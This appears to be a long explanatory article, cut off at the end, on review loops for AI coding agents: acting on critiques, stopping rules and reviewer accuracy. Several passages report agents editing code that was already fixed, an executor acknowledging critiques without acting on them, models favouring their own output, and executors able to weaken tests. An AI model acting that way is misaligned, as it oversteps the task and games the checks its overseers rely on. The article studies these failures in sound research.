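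In arithmetic, a reviewer told to recompute the answer still approved 72% of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it approved 1%. On code, the same rule cut the 8-billion-parameter reviewer's gap from 38 points to 23, but raised the 1.7-billion-parameter reviewer's from 59 to 64, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method needs a reviewer that can do the task itself. The extra work may be worthwhile for a short function, but for a large change the reviewer would have to write most of the code again, and reviewing would no longer take less work than writing.

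## What executors do with the plans and critiques they receive

A reviewer's rejection improves the code only if the executor then writes a better version, and a model can find an error without fixing it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models reconsidered their answers to a set of multiple-choice questions. They changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could detect errors to some extent, but their accuracy hardly improved.

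### Four responses to a critique

The hotel's function can show each of the possible outcomes. After its first revision, it sorts the date ranges but still mishandles nested ones:

```python
def merge_ranges(ranges):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(ranges):
        if merged and start <= last_end:
            start, _ = merged.pop()   # overlap: reopen the previous range
        merged.append((start, end))
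        last_end = end
    return merged
```

Suppose a reviewer reports this bug and gives 1–10 March and 2–4 March as an example. The executor fixes the bug correctly if it adds the missing line, `end = max(end, last_end)`, inside the `if`.

An executor may instead replace the old error with a new one. For example, it might decide that the longer range should come last and sort the ranges by end date. The function then handles 2–4 March before 1–10 March and returns 2–10 March. The end date is now right and the developer's one test still passes, but the hotel will take bookings for 1 March, when it is closed.

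The executor might also make no change, and return the same code with a comment saying that it merges overlapping ranges.

Damage to working code usually starts with a mistaken critique. Suppose a function correctly merges a hotel's overlapping closure periods, but the reviewer wrongly assumes that each end date is the day the hotel reopens, and objects to the `<=` in the date comparison. The executor changes it to `<`, and the function no longer merges 1–5 March with 5–8 March, although both periods include 5 March.

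In the earlier equations, $s$ was the chance that revising a rejected wrong program fixes it. It depends on two things:

$$s = u \times q$$

Here $u$ is the chance that the executor changes the code, and $q$ is the chance that the changed version is correct. An executor that acts on every critique and gets 30% of its changes right has the same $s$ as one that acts on only half the critiques and gets 60% of its changes right. The first needs better critiques or more skill, while the second mainly needs to act on more of the critiques.

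### Changed answers that are still wrong

In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) measured how often models were wrong after changing their answers. They gave mathematics and science questions to five models, from the very small Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4.1. In some tests a model reviewed its own answer once, and in others three copies of a model read each other's answers over five rounds. Across 14 combinations of model, questions and method, between 53% and 94% of changed answers were wrong. The lowest figure came from Gemini 2.5 Flash on graduate-level science questions, and the highest from Llama on school arithmetic.

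Tanveer describes these as revisions that followed a flagged error. But Nilayam and colleagues counted every changed answer as a "detection", even if the change came from random variation or a difference in format. None of the tasks involved code.

More rounds can improve expected accuracy even when most changes are wrong, although some researchers conclude otherwise. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. When copies of GPT-4.1 discussed competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2% even though 84% of the changed answers were wrong. Part of that gain probably came from taking the majority answer.

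The rate at which review damages correct answers matters more, and the paper's figures for it are hard to reconcile. Nilayam and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of changes started from a correct answer. But when GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to the science questions, accuracy fell by two percentage points even though 43 of its 126 changes produced a correct answer. It must therefore have lost about 55 correct answers, either by changing them or by replying in a form the grader couldn't read.

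### Critiques that change nothing

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the executor acts on a critique. It compares a team of a planner, an executor and a reviewer with a team of three peers who discuss a shared answer and must all approve it. Both teams worked on 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, with the same model, gpt-oss-120b, in every role. After a failed submission, both could try again with feedback from an evaluator that had the reference answer.

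| Result | Planner, executor and reviewer | Three peers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Objections that pointed to a real error (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques that changed the answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate after review | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers kept despite a false objection | 92% | 71% |
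| Tokens per problem | 400,000 | 616,000 |

The dedicated reviewer was right more often when it objected, but the executor usually kept its answer. In one run the reviewer supplied a corrected final answer, but the loop submitted the old one.

Some of this difference comes from the rules of the two systems. The peers could rewrite the shared answer themselves, and one unconvinced peer could block it, whereas the executor could leave an objection unanswered. The executor's changes also seem to have led to repairs less often. If the two rates in the table cover the same critiques, about 15% of its changes led to a repair, compared with 31% for the peers.

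Yang and colleagues then tried two ways to make the executor more responsive to critiques. When it had to acknowledge each critique in words, it changed its answer after only 17.5% of useful critiques, and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. Apparently it could satisfy the instruction by acknowledging the problem without changing its answer. Placing the critique directly in the executor's working context raised the share solved to 86.3%. They see this as a sign that direct delivery helps an executor act on critiques. But the executor changed its answer after only 22.7% of them, a smaller share than in the original system, so something else must explain at least part of the improvement.

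In a smaller test with Gemma 3 27B, the dedicated reviewer was again more precise and the executor again ignored it more often, but the ranking of the methods by accuracy changed. So acting on more critiques doesn't guarantee a better result. An executor that ignores critiques also ignores mistaken ones. In Tanveer's experiment, this preserved 15 of the 18 correct answers that Gemini wrongly rejected.

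### Obeying a wrong instruction

In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (July 2026), Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues tested what happens when an executor receives a bad critique. They gave five models 538 faulty Python programs, each with its problem description and an instruction that read like a review comment. Correct instructions described the real bug, while wrong ones confidently blamed another part of the code and told the model to change it. The table shows how many programs passed all their tests afterwards, calculated from the paper's counts.

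| Model | Correct instruction | Wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

The three open models (Kimi, GLM and Qwen) did worse with a wrong instruction than with no instruction. In one case, a program called a method named `to_back`, but the method's definition had the misspelt name `to_backt`. Qwen3-Coder was given an instruction that wrongly placed the bug in the code for right turns. It rewrote that code and left the misspelling, and the program passed 5 of its 99 tests.

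In a separate request, the models were asked whether each wrong instruction identified the real bug, and they mostly answered that it didn't. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that models recognise a wrong instruction and follow it anyway. But the request for code didn't include that question, and the models ran with little or no reasoning, so they may not have assessed the instruction before following it. An executor that had to assess each critique first might do better. The models also fixed more than half of the programs despite the wrong instructions, so they often didn't follow them.

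The next experiment used the programs that failed more tests after the wrong instruction than before it. The models received up to five more wrong instructions, each based on the latest code, along with a failing test. Most of the programs did not recover. The models then had up to five rounds to repair the programs that were still failing, using test results but no instructions. Most still failed, and the successful repairs came mainly in the first two rounds.

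Jaiswal and colleagues call this damage irrecoverable, which is too strong. The model had already failed several times on the programs in the final stage, so they were probably harder than average. According to the paper's description of its code, a run counted as recovered only if every test passed, so a model that undid all the damage but left the original bug still failed. One of the successful examples was really a fresh attempt, because the model had produced no code in the previous stage and started from an empty file. It wrote a program that passed 100 of 134 tests in the first round and all of them in the third.

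Agents can also mislead themselves. *Failure as a Process* (2026) studied coding agents that work through a command line. The agent repaired the wrong problem in 24% of failed runs, and those runs accounted for 39% of the wasted work. Once an agent had settled on a wrong diagnosis, further repairs rarely helped.

### Editing code that is already correct

When a reviewer rejects correct code, it asks the executor to fix something that isn't broken. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, created a similar situation with 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified. They applied the correct fix first, then gave the agent the original bug report. The agent could add tests or comments but should have left the rest of the code alone. The five models they tested made unnecessary changes in 35–65% of cases.

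Any change to the code counted as a failure, whether or not it broke anything, so this figure doesn't measure how often the models damaged the code. The result depended heavily on the instructions. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
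| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

With either of the last two instructions, Sonnet detected in about 80% of runs that the bug was already gone. It often edited the code anyway unless the instruction explicitly allowed it to make no change.

That permission also made both models more likely to leave faulty code alone. For 150 of the problems, Gloaguen and colleagues applied a faulty patch by a weaker model instead of the correct fix. With only the bug report, Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 71% of these cases, and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. With permission to make no change, the figures rose to 81% and 94%. The share of problems solved fell from 8.7% to 6.0% for Sonnet and from 5.3% to 2.9% for GPT-5.4 mini, though differences this small could be due to chance.

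The faulty patch did more harm than the change of instruction. Without the patch, Sonnet solved 27% of the same problems and GPT-5.4 mini solved 24%. An incomplete fix may handle the example in the bug report, just as the hotel's sorted function handled the first reviewer's example. An agent that checks only the bug report's example will then conclude nothing is wrong.

Even when code needs fixing, models often change too much of it. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2026) planted one to four single-line bugs in each program and told models to fix them with as few edits as possible. GPT-5.1-Codex's versions passed the tests 76% of the time, but only about 40% of its edits were necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed almost as often, and about 72% of its edits were necessary. In a smaller test, up to three rounds of revision raised pass rates but didn't make the edits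 more precise, even when the models could see test results. In a review loop, the reviewer has to check the unnecessary edits too.

### Advice before coding and review afterwards

A stronger model could also give its advice before the executor writes anything. *Review Beats Planning* (Miller, March 2026) compared the two approaches, using Qwen2.5-Coder-14B as the coder and the larger Qwen3-32B as the adviser. In the planning condition, the adviser suggested an algorithm and listed unusual cases before the coder started. In the review condition, the coder wrote the program first, the adviser looked for bugs, and the coder revised it once if the adviser found any. The table gives results on the 164 problems in HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to HumanEval.

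| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Coder alone | 78.0% |
| Adviser alone | 84.1% |
| Plan, then code | 75.6% |
| Code, then review and fix | 87.8% |
| The same, with a more detailed task description for the reviewer | 88.4% |
| Code, review and fix, then up to three retries using visible tests | 90.2% |

The paper's introduction attributes a gain of 10.4 percentage points and a score of 90.2% to review, but its tables show that these figures come from different versions. One gained 10.4 points and scored 88.4%, while the other gained 12.2 points, with help from test results, and scored 90.2%.

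The gain from review is large, but the loss from planning is only four problems and could be chance. Miller examined 15 problems that the coder solved alone but failed with a plan. In seven, the coder used a library function from the plan without importing it. In five, the plan's approach was sound but the coder introduced a bug while implementing it. In two, the plan added complexity to handle cases that didn't exist. In the last, the plan corrected a deliberately misspelt variable name in the task, so the function no longer matched the tests.

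Missing imports are a weakness of this small coder more than of planning in general. Miller also mentions that the coder received a list of allowed imports in the review condition. If it had no such list in the planning condition, review had an advantage in the comparison. On MBPP+, where the task description is usually one line, review raised the score only from 67.5% to 69.8%. Miller attributes this small gain to the reviewer's need for a detailed description to judge code against.

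A plan for how to work may be more useful than advice about the solution. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs by agents with four different models on SWE-bench problems. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, write a patch and validate it. Agents solved more problems with this plan than without one, and reminding them of it every five steps helped further. But they did worse with a poor plan than with none. Even a sensible extra step, such as running the project's existing tests first, could make results worse if it didn't suit the way the model usually worked.

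The agents didn't always follow the plan, and GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found a similar pattern in real projects, where developers keep standing instructions for agents in a file. Average compliance was 59.8% across 2,053 instructions that the study could check against the agents' changes. Compliance split sharply between instructions that agents always followed and instructions that they never followed.

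### Errors inherited from the plan

An executor that follows its plan faithfully will also reproduce the plan's mistakes. Suppose the hotel's planner had written, "When two ranges overlap, join them and use the end date of the second." For 1–10 March and 2–4 March, this gives 1–4 March. The executor writes code that does this, and a reviewer who compares the code with the plan, however carefully, finds that they match and approves the code. Tests that a model writes from the plan will also check for 1–4 March, so the faulty code will pass.

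Checking code against a mistaken plan can also break correct code. If the executor notices the plan's mistake and keeps the later end date, the function is right but doesn't match the plan. The reviewer then rejects it, and the executor puts the mistake back in.

If one plan in ten contains a mistake like this, a loop that makes its code match the plan perfectly will still get one task in ten wrong, however many rounds it runs. The reviewer therefore needs the user's original request as well as the plan, and an instruction to check the code against the request. This would be enough to catch the error with nested ranges.

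Another option is to review the plan before writing code, as *Adversarial Review* requires. This can prevent a lot of rework, but plan reviewers can miss errors too, as the judges did in the study of household chores.

People don't always check plans carefully either. In *Waypoint* (2026), a study of how developers plan with coding agents, six participants described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or approving them without close review. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line, which gave a second chance to catch mistakes. Another barely reviewed the finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown", meaning the plan.

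## When to stop and which version to keep

A loop eventually has to stop and deliver one of the versions it has produced. It might stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the reviewer approves, when the code no longer changes, when a score no longer improves, or when the tests pass.

These rules can deliver different programs from the same loop. Suppose the hotel's loop carried on after the reviewer approved the sorted version, and later reviews raised the complaints described earlier. It would produce these versions:

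- **Version 1** works only if the ranges arrive in date order.
- **Version 2** sorts the ranges but mishandles nested ones.
- **Version 3** keeps the later end date and is correct.
- **Version 4** also merges closures on consecutive days, which the task didn't ask for.
- **Version 5** is the same as version 3, and the loop then alternates between the two.

| Rule | Version delivered | Result |
|---|---|---|
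| Stop when the developer's one test passes | 1 | Wrong |
| Stop when the number of passing tests no longer rises | 2 | Wrong |
| Stop when the reviewer approves | 2 | Wrong |
| Stop when the code no longer changes | None, because the loop never stops | |
| Stop after four versions | 4 | Wrong |
| Stop after five versions | 5 | Correct, by luck |

A loop that stops only when the reviewer approves the code won't revise code that the reviewer thinks is right. But any bugs the reviewer misses will remain, and the loop will never end if the reviewer keeps objecting.

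A cap on rounds prevents endless loops and excessive bills, but it delivers whichever version is current when the loop stops. Cim and colleagues found that one open model, Laguna-XS.2, often broke a correct patch and repaired it later. On tasks in nine programming languages, this happened in 31% of the runs that reached a correct patch. Stopping between the two edits would have delivered the broken version.

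A limit on turns can also allow for longer tasks. *EET* (2026) describes a method by Gao and Peng that sets the first limit at the 25th percentile of turns in earlier runs and allows one extension, to the median. EET's own method uses experience from earlier tasks to decide when to stop. With GPT-5-mini, it cut the cost of three coding agents by 19–55%, and none of them solved fewer problems.

### Loops without a working limit

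Some agent programs have no limit on their loops, or have one in the wrong place. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 6,549 public code repositories for such programs. Its tool reads the code without running it, translates programs built with any of eight agent frameworks into a common form, and maps which steps can lead to which others. It then looks for cycles that keep calling a model or tool, or keep adding to the message history, and checks whether any limit covers the whole cycle.

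The tool found 340 candidates, which GPT-5.5 narrowed to 74. Two of the researchers read each one and confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects. The other six had a limit in a form the tool couldn't recognise. The tool also missed at least seven loops, which the researchers found by checking alerts from two other methods. They confirmed the loops by reading the code, so the results show that these programs could run forever, not that they have.

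The most common cause, with 17 cases, was retrying after an error without a limit. The LiteRAG project, for example, keeps requesting a plan from a model until it gets one that it can read and accept, so the loop continues for as long as the model writes bad plans. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, the program responds to an empty answer by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and trying again, which makes each retry longer and more expensive than the last.

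Hou and colleagues also warn that a limit on an inner loop doesn't limit the loop around it. An executor limited to 20 turns per attempt can still run forever if the reviewer can send the work back any number of times.

### Stopping when the output no longer changes

Stopping the loop when its output no longer changes avoids rounds that do nothing. But this rule can't end a loop that keeps cycling through the same versions, and it accepts wrong code that the loop is no longer changing.

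*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, a June 2026 paper by Sahil Shrivastava, tested this rule on 60 questions that require facts from several passages. For six rounds, one copy of Llama 3.1 8B wrote an answer and another criticised it. Shrivastava saved every draft and applied each stopping rule to the same drafts, so differences between the rules didn't come from chance variation in the writing.

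The rule stopped the loop when the distance in meaning between consecutive drafts stayed below 0.06 for two rounds, or when a judge model's quality score no longer rose. The full method also stopped if the critic approved.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Meaning no longer changes | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
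| Three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Full method | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best-scoring draft, chosen afterwards | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

Stopping based on the distance signal saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but always stopping after three rounds saved more. The full method stopped earlier than the distance signal alone, but it used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds because the judge had to score every draft. The critic's approval never stopped a run early.

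Revision didn't improve these answers on average, and keeping the first draft scored higher on average than any other practical rule. Picking the highest-scoring draft of each answer gave a much higher average, which suggests that choosing the right draft matters more than deciding when to stop. But the same noisy judge picked and graded those drafts, so part of the gain comes from scores that were too high by chance. The judge also saw the reference answers, which a real loop wouldn't have. The answers were short, so revision may have more to improve in a task like programming.

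An earlier version of the project included a theorem, based on Banach's fixed-point theorem, that the loop always converges to a single final answer. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has shown that language models meet the condition of Banach's theorem, and because a model can give different outputs for the same input. In the experiment, the distance between drafts fell on average, but it fell at every round in only about 5% of runs. The replacement theorem proves only that the loop stops by the time it reaches its cap.

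### Stopping when the score no longer improves

A loop with a reliable score can compare the likely gain from another round with the cost. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) did this for programs that models were revising to run faster and use less memory. A program that failed its tests scored 0, and the most efficient programs scored 1. The loop always kept the best version so far, so a bad revision couldn't lower the score.

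Let $x_k$ be the best score after $k$ rounds, $\beta$ the value of a perfect score, and $c$ the cost of a round. If the expected gain shrinks as the score rises, as it did for all three models they tested, the best policy is to stop when

$$\beta\,E[x_{k+1}-x_k] \le c$$

A round with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about one cent. If a perfect score is worth 20 cents, the loop should stop once the next round is expected to add no more than 0.05 to the score. This means stopping when the score reaches a fixed threshold, whatever the round. Hammar and colleagues estimated the thresholds from 50 tasks and tested them on 50 others. The thresholds gave better value than any fixed number of rounds from one to six.

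Stopping once the score reaches a threshold prevents unnecessary rounds on code that is already good enough. It doesn't help when the agent can't solve the task, because a program stuck at a score of zero never reaches the threshold and the loop runs until the cap. Stopping at the first round without improvement would avoid that, but it would also abandon a fix that needs two edits if the first edit alone doesn't raise the score. Any stopping rule based on the score also misses faults that the score doesn't measure.

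### Stopping when the tests pass

Coding agents often keep working after the tests they run have passed. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified and graded the intermediate patches with hidden tests. Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its first passing test. This extra work accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs in the agent program mini-SWE-agent and 66% in SWE-agent.

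One simple rule is to stop the agent once it has passed its tests twice without changing the patch in between. On 386 new runs in mini-SWE-agent, this cut the cost by 23% and lowered the share of problems solved by 1.0 percentage point. The experiment was too small to rule out a drop of more than two points.

The loss from stopping early depends on what the agent would have done next. Yang and colleagues write the change in the share solved as

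$$\Delta Q = -r\,u\,\delta$$

where $r$ is the share of runs that the rule stops, $u$ is the share of those in which the agent would have changed the patch later, and $\delta$ is the net share of those changes that would have turned a wrong patch into a correct one. With invented values of $r = 0.8$, $u = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.09$, stopping loses 2.9 points. If only 10% of the stopped runs would have changed their patch, it loses 0.7.

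Stopping early lowered the score by 2.8 points in SWE-agent and 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent. The drop was larger in SWE-agent mainly because it changed its patch after a pass much more often. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stopping early helped because the later changes broke more patches than they repaired.

A perfect rule that could stop a run at any step would save 73–90% of the cost. Only about half of the savings would come from stopping as soon as the patch is correct, and the rest would come from giving up immediately on runs that never succeed. An agent can't know while it is working whether its patch is correct or whether the run will ever succeed.

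The tests may also be too weak to justify stopping. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* that many wrong patches pass the tests an agent writes for its own work. Training raised the share of passing patches that were correct from 26.8% to 41.7%, but most were still wrong.

### Choosing among past versions

The last version is the best only if no revision made the code worse. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 914 failed SWE-bench runs in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 97 of them, the agent wrote something close to the reference fix and then overwrote or corrupted it. In five runs, an intermediate patch was identical to the reference fix, and all five patches passed the benchmark's tests when the researchers resubmitted them.

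Kim and colleagues suggest freezing an edit once it passes the project's existing tests. But they found the five patches by comparing them with the reference fix, which an agent doesn't have. Existing tests often pass before anyone has fixed the bug, so an agent following this rule could also freeze a wrong patch.

In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (2026), Cagan, Fard and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital compared choosing a past version with steering the loop as it ran. The task was classifying clinical notes rather than writing code. Llama 3.1 70B decided whether notes recorded a symptom, then rewrote its own instructions based on its mistakes. It did this for seven rounds on 200 notes, and the researchers tested the results on 200 others.

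The loop swung between versions of the instructions that found every case of brain fog in the test notes and versions that found none. Brain fog appeared in 3% of the notes, so the versions that found none were still 95–97% accurate.

To steady the loop, the researchers added an agent that told it to try another direction whenever the results did not improve. Separately, they ran all seven rounds and chose the version that scored best on the first 200 notes. The table gives F1 scores on the test notes.

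| Symptom | First version | Seventh version | Best result with steering | Chosen past version | Best version in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Chest pain | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Choosing a past version worked better than steering for two symptoms and equally well for the third. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), Massachusetts General Hospital's summary for general readers, attributes this to steering making the swings worse. According to the paper, steering instead reduced the swings on the first set of notes but made the instructions fit those notes too closely.

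Selection chose the first version for all three symptoms, so it prevented harm but gained nothing over stopping after one round. It also missed a much better version for brain fog. Each set of 200 notes had only about six positives, which made the scores unreliable for identifying the best version.

For code, a similar rule is to let the agent finish and, if the final version hasn't passed its tests, return to the last one that did. In the study by Yang and colleagues, this raised the share of problems solved by 0.3 or 1.3 percentage points, depending on how they extracted the patches for grading. It saves no money because the agent still completes the run.

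### Keeping a revision only if it breaks nothing

A loop can also guard against harm at every round by keeping a revision only if it passes every test that the previous version passed. If $P(C)$ is the set of tests that code $C$ passes, the loop replaces $C$ with $C'$ only when

$$P(C) \subseteq P(C')$$

Suppose the hotel has four tests, and the current version is the one that sorts the ranges but mishandles nested ones. The executor proposes three different revisions:

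| Code | Overlapping | Out of order | Nested | Sharing one day | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | |
| A: sorts by end date | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Keep |
| B: keeps the later end date, but changes `<=` to `<` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Reject |
| C: keeps the later end date | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Keep |

The rule accepts revision A, although A fixes nothing and returns a different wrong answer for nested ranges. Requiring at least one more passing test would prevent this. The rule rejects B, which fixes nested ranges but also causes damage. The executor then has to make that fix again without the damage, as C does.

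This is stricter than counting failures, which would accept a revision that fixed two tests and broke one. But it can't detect damage that no test covers. Without the test for ranges that share a day, the loop would accept B.

A wrong test can make the rule keep a bug in the code. If a model wrote the nested test from the mistaken plan described earlier, the current version passes the test and any revision that gives the right answer fails it, so the rule rejects the fix.

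The rule also fails if the executor can weaken the tests. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a separate agent writes the tests without seeing the proposed fix, and the agent revising the code can't change them. This stops one agent's mistake from shaping both the code and its tests, but the two agents can still misread the task in the same way.

### Recording why the loop stopped

When a loop hits its cap, it may deliver code that the reviewer has just rejected, or a revision that nobody has reviewed. If the log records only that the run finished, a developer can't tell this code from approved code. In Tanveer's experiment, answers that Gemini approved were about twice as likely to be correct as those the executor revised without another review.

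Running out of budget doesn't prove that the code is wrong either. *TurnCost* (2026) uses a collection of agent runs that excludes any run that reached its turn limit, even if its patch solved the problem. Estimates of how often agents succeed or how long they take would omit many of the longest runs if they were based on such a collection.

The log should record the reason for stopping separately from any test results, and identify the exact version that each approval or test result refers to. The program should save the reason when it decides to stop. An early version of Shrivastava's system worked out the reason afterwards and checked the stopping rules in a different order from the loop, so the logged reason could be wrong.

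## Whether the findings hold in real projects and with current models

Much of the controlled evidence comes from small models, short programs and a single round of revision. Verma's largest model had 7 billion parameters, HumanEval consists of single functions, and Tanveer's executor revised each answer only once. Software teams use far stronger models, and their changes must fit into large codebases that other people wrote and still depend on.

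Some of the findings describe how particular models behaved, and results from newer models have already weakened several of them. In 2023, GPT-4 lost accuracy when it revised its own answers, but three of the seven models that Liu and Meng tested in 2026 did not. Anchoring on a failed program also harmed Verma's 7B model less than the smaller ones, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still did better with fresh attempts.

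Other conclusions would hold for a model of any strength. If approval ends the loop, a bug the reviewer misses stays in the code, and no reviewer can supply a requirement the user hasn't decided on.

The harm from false approvals still depends on how many wrong programs the reviewer rejects. In the earlier example of a loop that revises rejected code until the reviewer approves it, 86% of approved programs were correct when the reviewer rejected 80% of wrong ones. With the other rates unchanged, that share rises to 99% if the reviewer rejects 99% of wrong programs and falls to 66% if it rejects only 30%, little better than the 60% of first drafts that were correct. Current models reject close to 99% of wrong programs when the programs are short and the bugs are planted, so the question is how well they review realistic changes.

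### Strong models on realistic changes

Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 grades AI-written changes on whether the project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the highest in a comparison Anthropic published. Maintainers also reject working code, for example because it is badly organised or does more than the task asked, so the score doesn't measure correctness. But it suggests that even the strongest executors leave a reviewer a lot of work, which high scores on SWE-bench Verified can hide.

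In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own work. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. A reviewer with that preference would be too quick to approve code from the same model. The research tasks weren't code reviews, though, and in Tanveer's experiment Gemini was too strict, rejecting a third of its own correct answers.

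Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested a strong reviewer directly on code, using 113 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks set in 91 real repositories. Three models attempted every task, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the resulting changes with access to the whole repository. To score the reviews, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol compare each change with a hidden reference solution and comment on the problems it found, which produced 882 comments. The reviewer found an average of 23% of these problems when it had only the change and the repository.

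The same reviewer ran in two review tools, and the table gives the results for one of them, Codex CLI. The table's last column is for reviewers that also had questions drawn from the coding agent's working record.

| Coding model | Problems in the reference comments | Found from the change and repository | Found with questions from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 355 | 99 (28%) | 129 (36%) |
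| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 342 | 92 (27%) | 124 (36%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 185 | 30 (16%) | 35 (19%) |

GPT-5.6 Sol left about half as many problems as the other two models, but the reviewer found a smaller share of them. The problems a stronger model leaves may be harder to find, or the reviewer, which was also GPT-5.6 Sol, may have missed them for the same reason it made them. GPT-5.6 Sol's work still had fewer undetected problems than GPT-5.5's, 155 compared with 256.

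These percentages count individual problems, whereas reviewer recall in the formula counts wrong programs. If a change has three problems and the reviewer has an independent 23% chance of finding each, it finds at least one 54% of the time. The 882 comments come from a comparison with one particular solution, so some may describe a reasonable alternative design as a fault.

Luo and colleagues checked their method on 100 pull requests written by people, and it recovered 81% of the human reviewers' comments. But the model compared a first draft with a later version, which the pull request's author had usually revised in response to those comments, so the comments were easier to reconstruct. The 51 of the 882 comments that explain why a change failed the benchmark's tests are better evidence. The reviewer found only 23% of these as well.

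### Showing the reviewer how the agent worked

The experiment mainly tested whether a reviewer does better when it can see the coding agent's working record. This record contains the user's request, the agent's messages, and the commands it ran with their output. Access to the full record raised the average share of problems found from 23% to 26%, but didn't help when GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its own code. The reviewers opened only about a tenth of the text, so they may have missed much of the useful information.

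The reviewer did better with a shorter version of the record that had only the user's request and the agent's messages, finding 29% of the problems. It found 30% when it first turned the record into a list of questions, each linked to an event in the record and a place in the code, and then checked them. Among problems that caused test failures, this method raised the share found from 23% to 40%. A typical review cost $1.13 to $2.06 with the list of questions, compared with $0.36 to $0.56 without the record.

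One task shows how the record can help. The agent had to extend cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects, so that it would keep the valid fields when others failed to convert. Developers can register their own conversion functions with the library, and the agent wrote in a message that its new code would still call them. The reviewer tested this claim with a function that always returned 999, but the new code ignored the function and returned 1. The result looked like an ordinary successful conversion, so a reviewer who hadn't read the message might never have thought to run this test.

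This seems to go against Cognition's experience that review works best when the reviewer and coder share no context. But the reviewers without the record also lacked the task description, which every other reviewer had. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowing what the user wanted. Testing a reviewer with the task description but no record would have shown how much.

The two kinds of review also found different problems. In GPT-5.5's code, reviewed in Codex CLI, both reviews found 71 problems, only the one using the list of questions found another 58, and only the one without the record found another 28. Together they found 44% of the problems. Running either review twice would probably have turned up some new problems too, so this doesn't prove that the reviewer without the record found its additional problems because of its fresh view.

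Luo and colleagues didn't measure how many of the reviewer's comments were unfounded, though such comments can be a serious problem in working projects. They cite a study of 3,109 pull requests by Chowdhury and colleagues, which found substantial noise in feedback from review agents, and a study by Lin and colleagues, in which developers rejected 56.3% of 31,073 comments from CodeRabbit's review tool. Some of the rejected comments were false alarms, while others repeated earlier points, fell outside the scope of the change or went against what the developer intended.

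A developer can ignore a useless review comment, but in an unattended loop the executor has to decide whether to act on it. Jaiswal and colleagues found that a confident but wrong instruction can mislead the executor.

Luo and colleagues also cite a much larger study by Zhong and colleagues, who examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects. They compared periods when people did the reviewing, when people had help from language models, and when agents took part. Some ways of adopting agents were associated with faster decisions, but not with better reviews. Projects also change in other ways over time, so agents may not have caused the faster decisions. Still, if adding an agent reviewer greatly improved reviews, a comparison this large should have been able to detect it.

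### Code that people have merged

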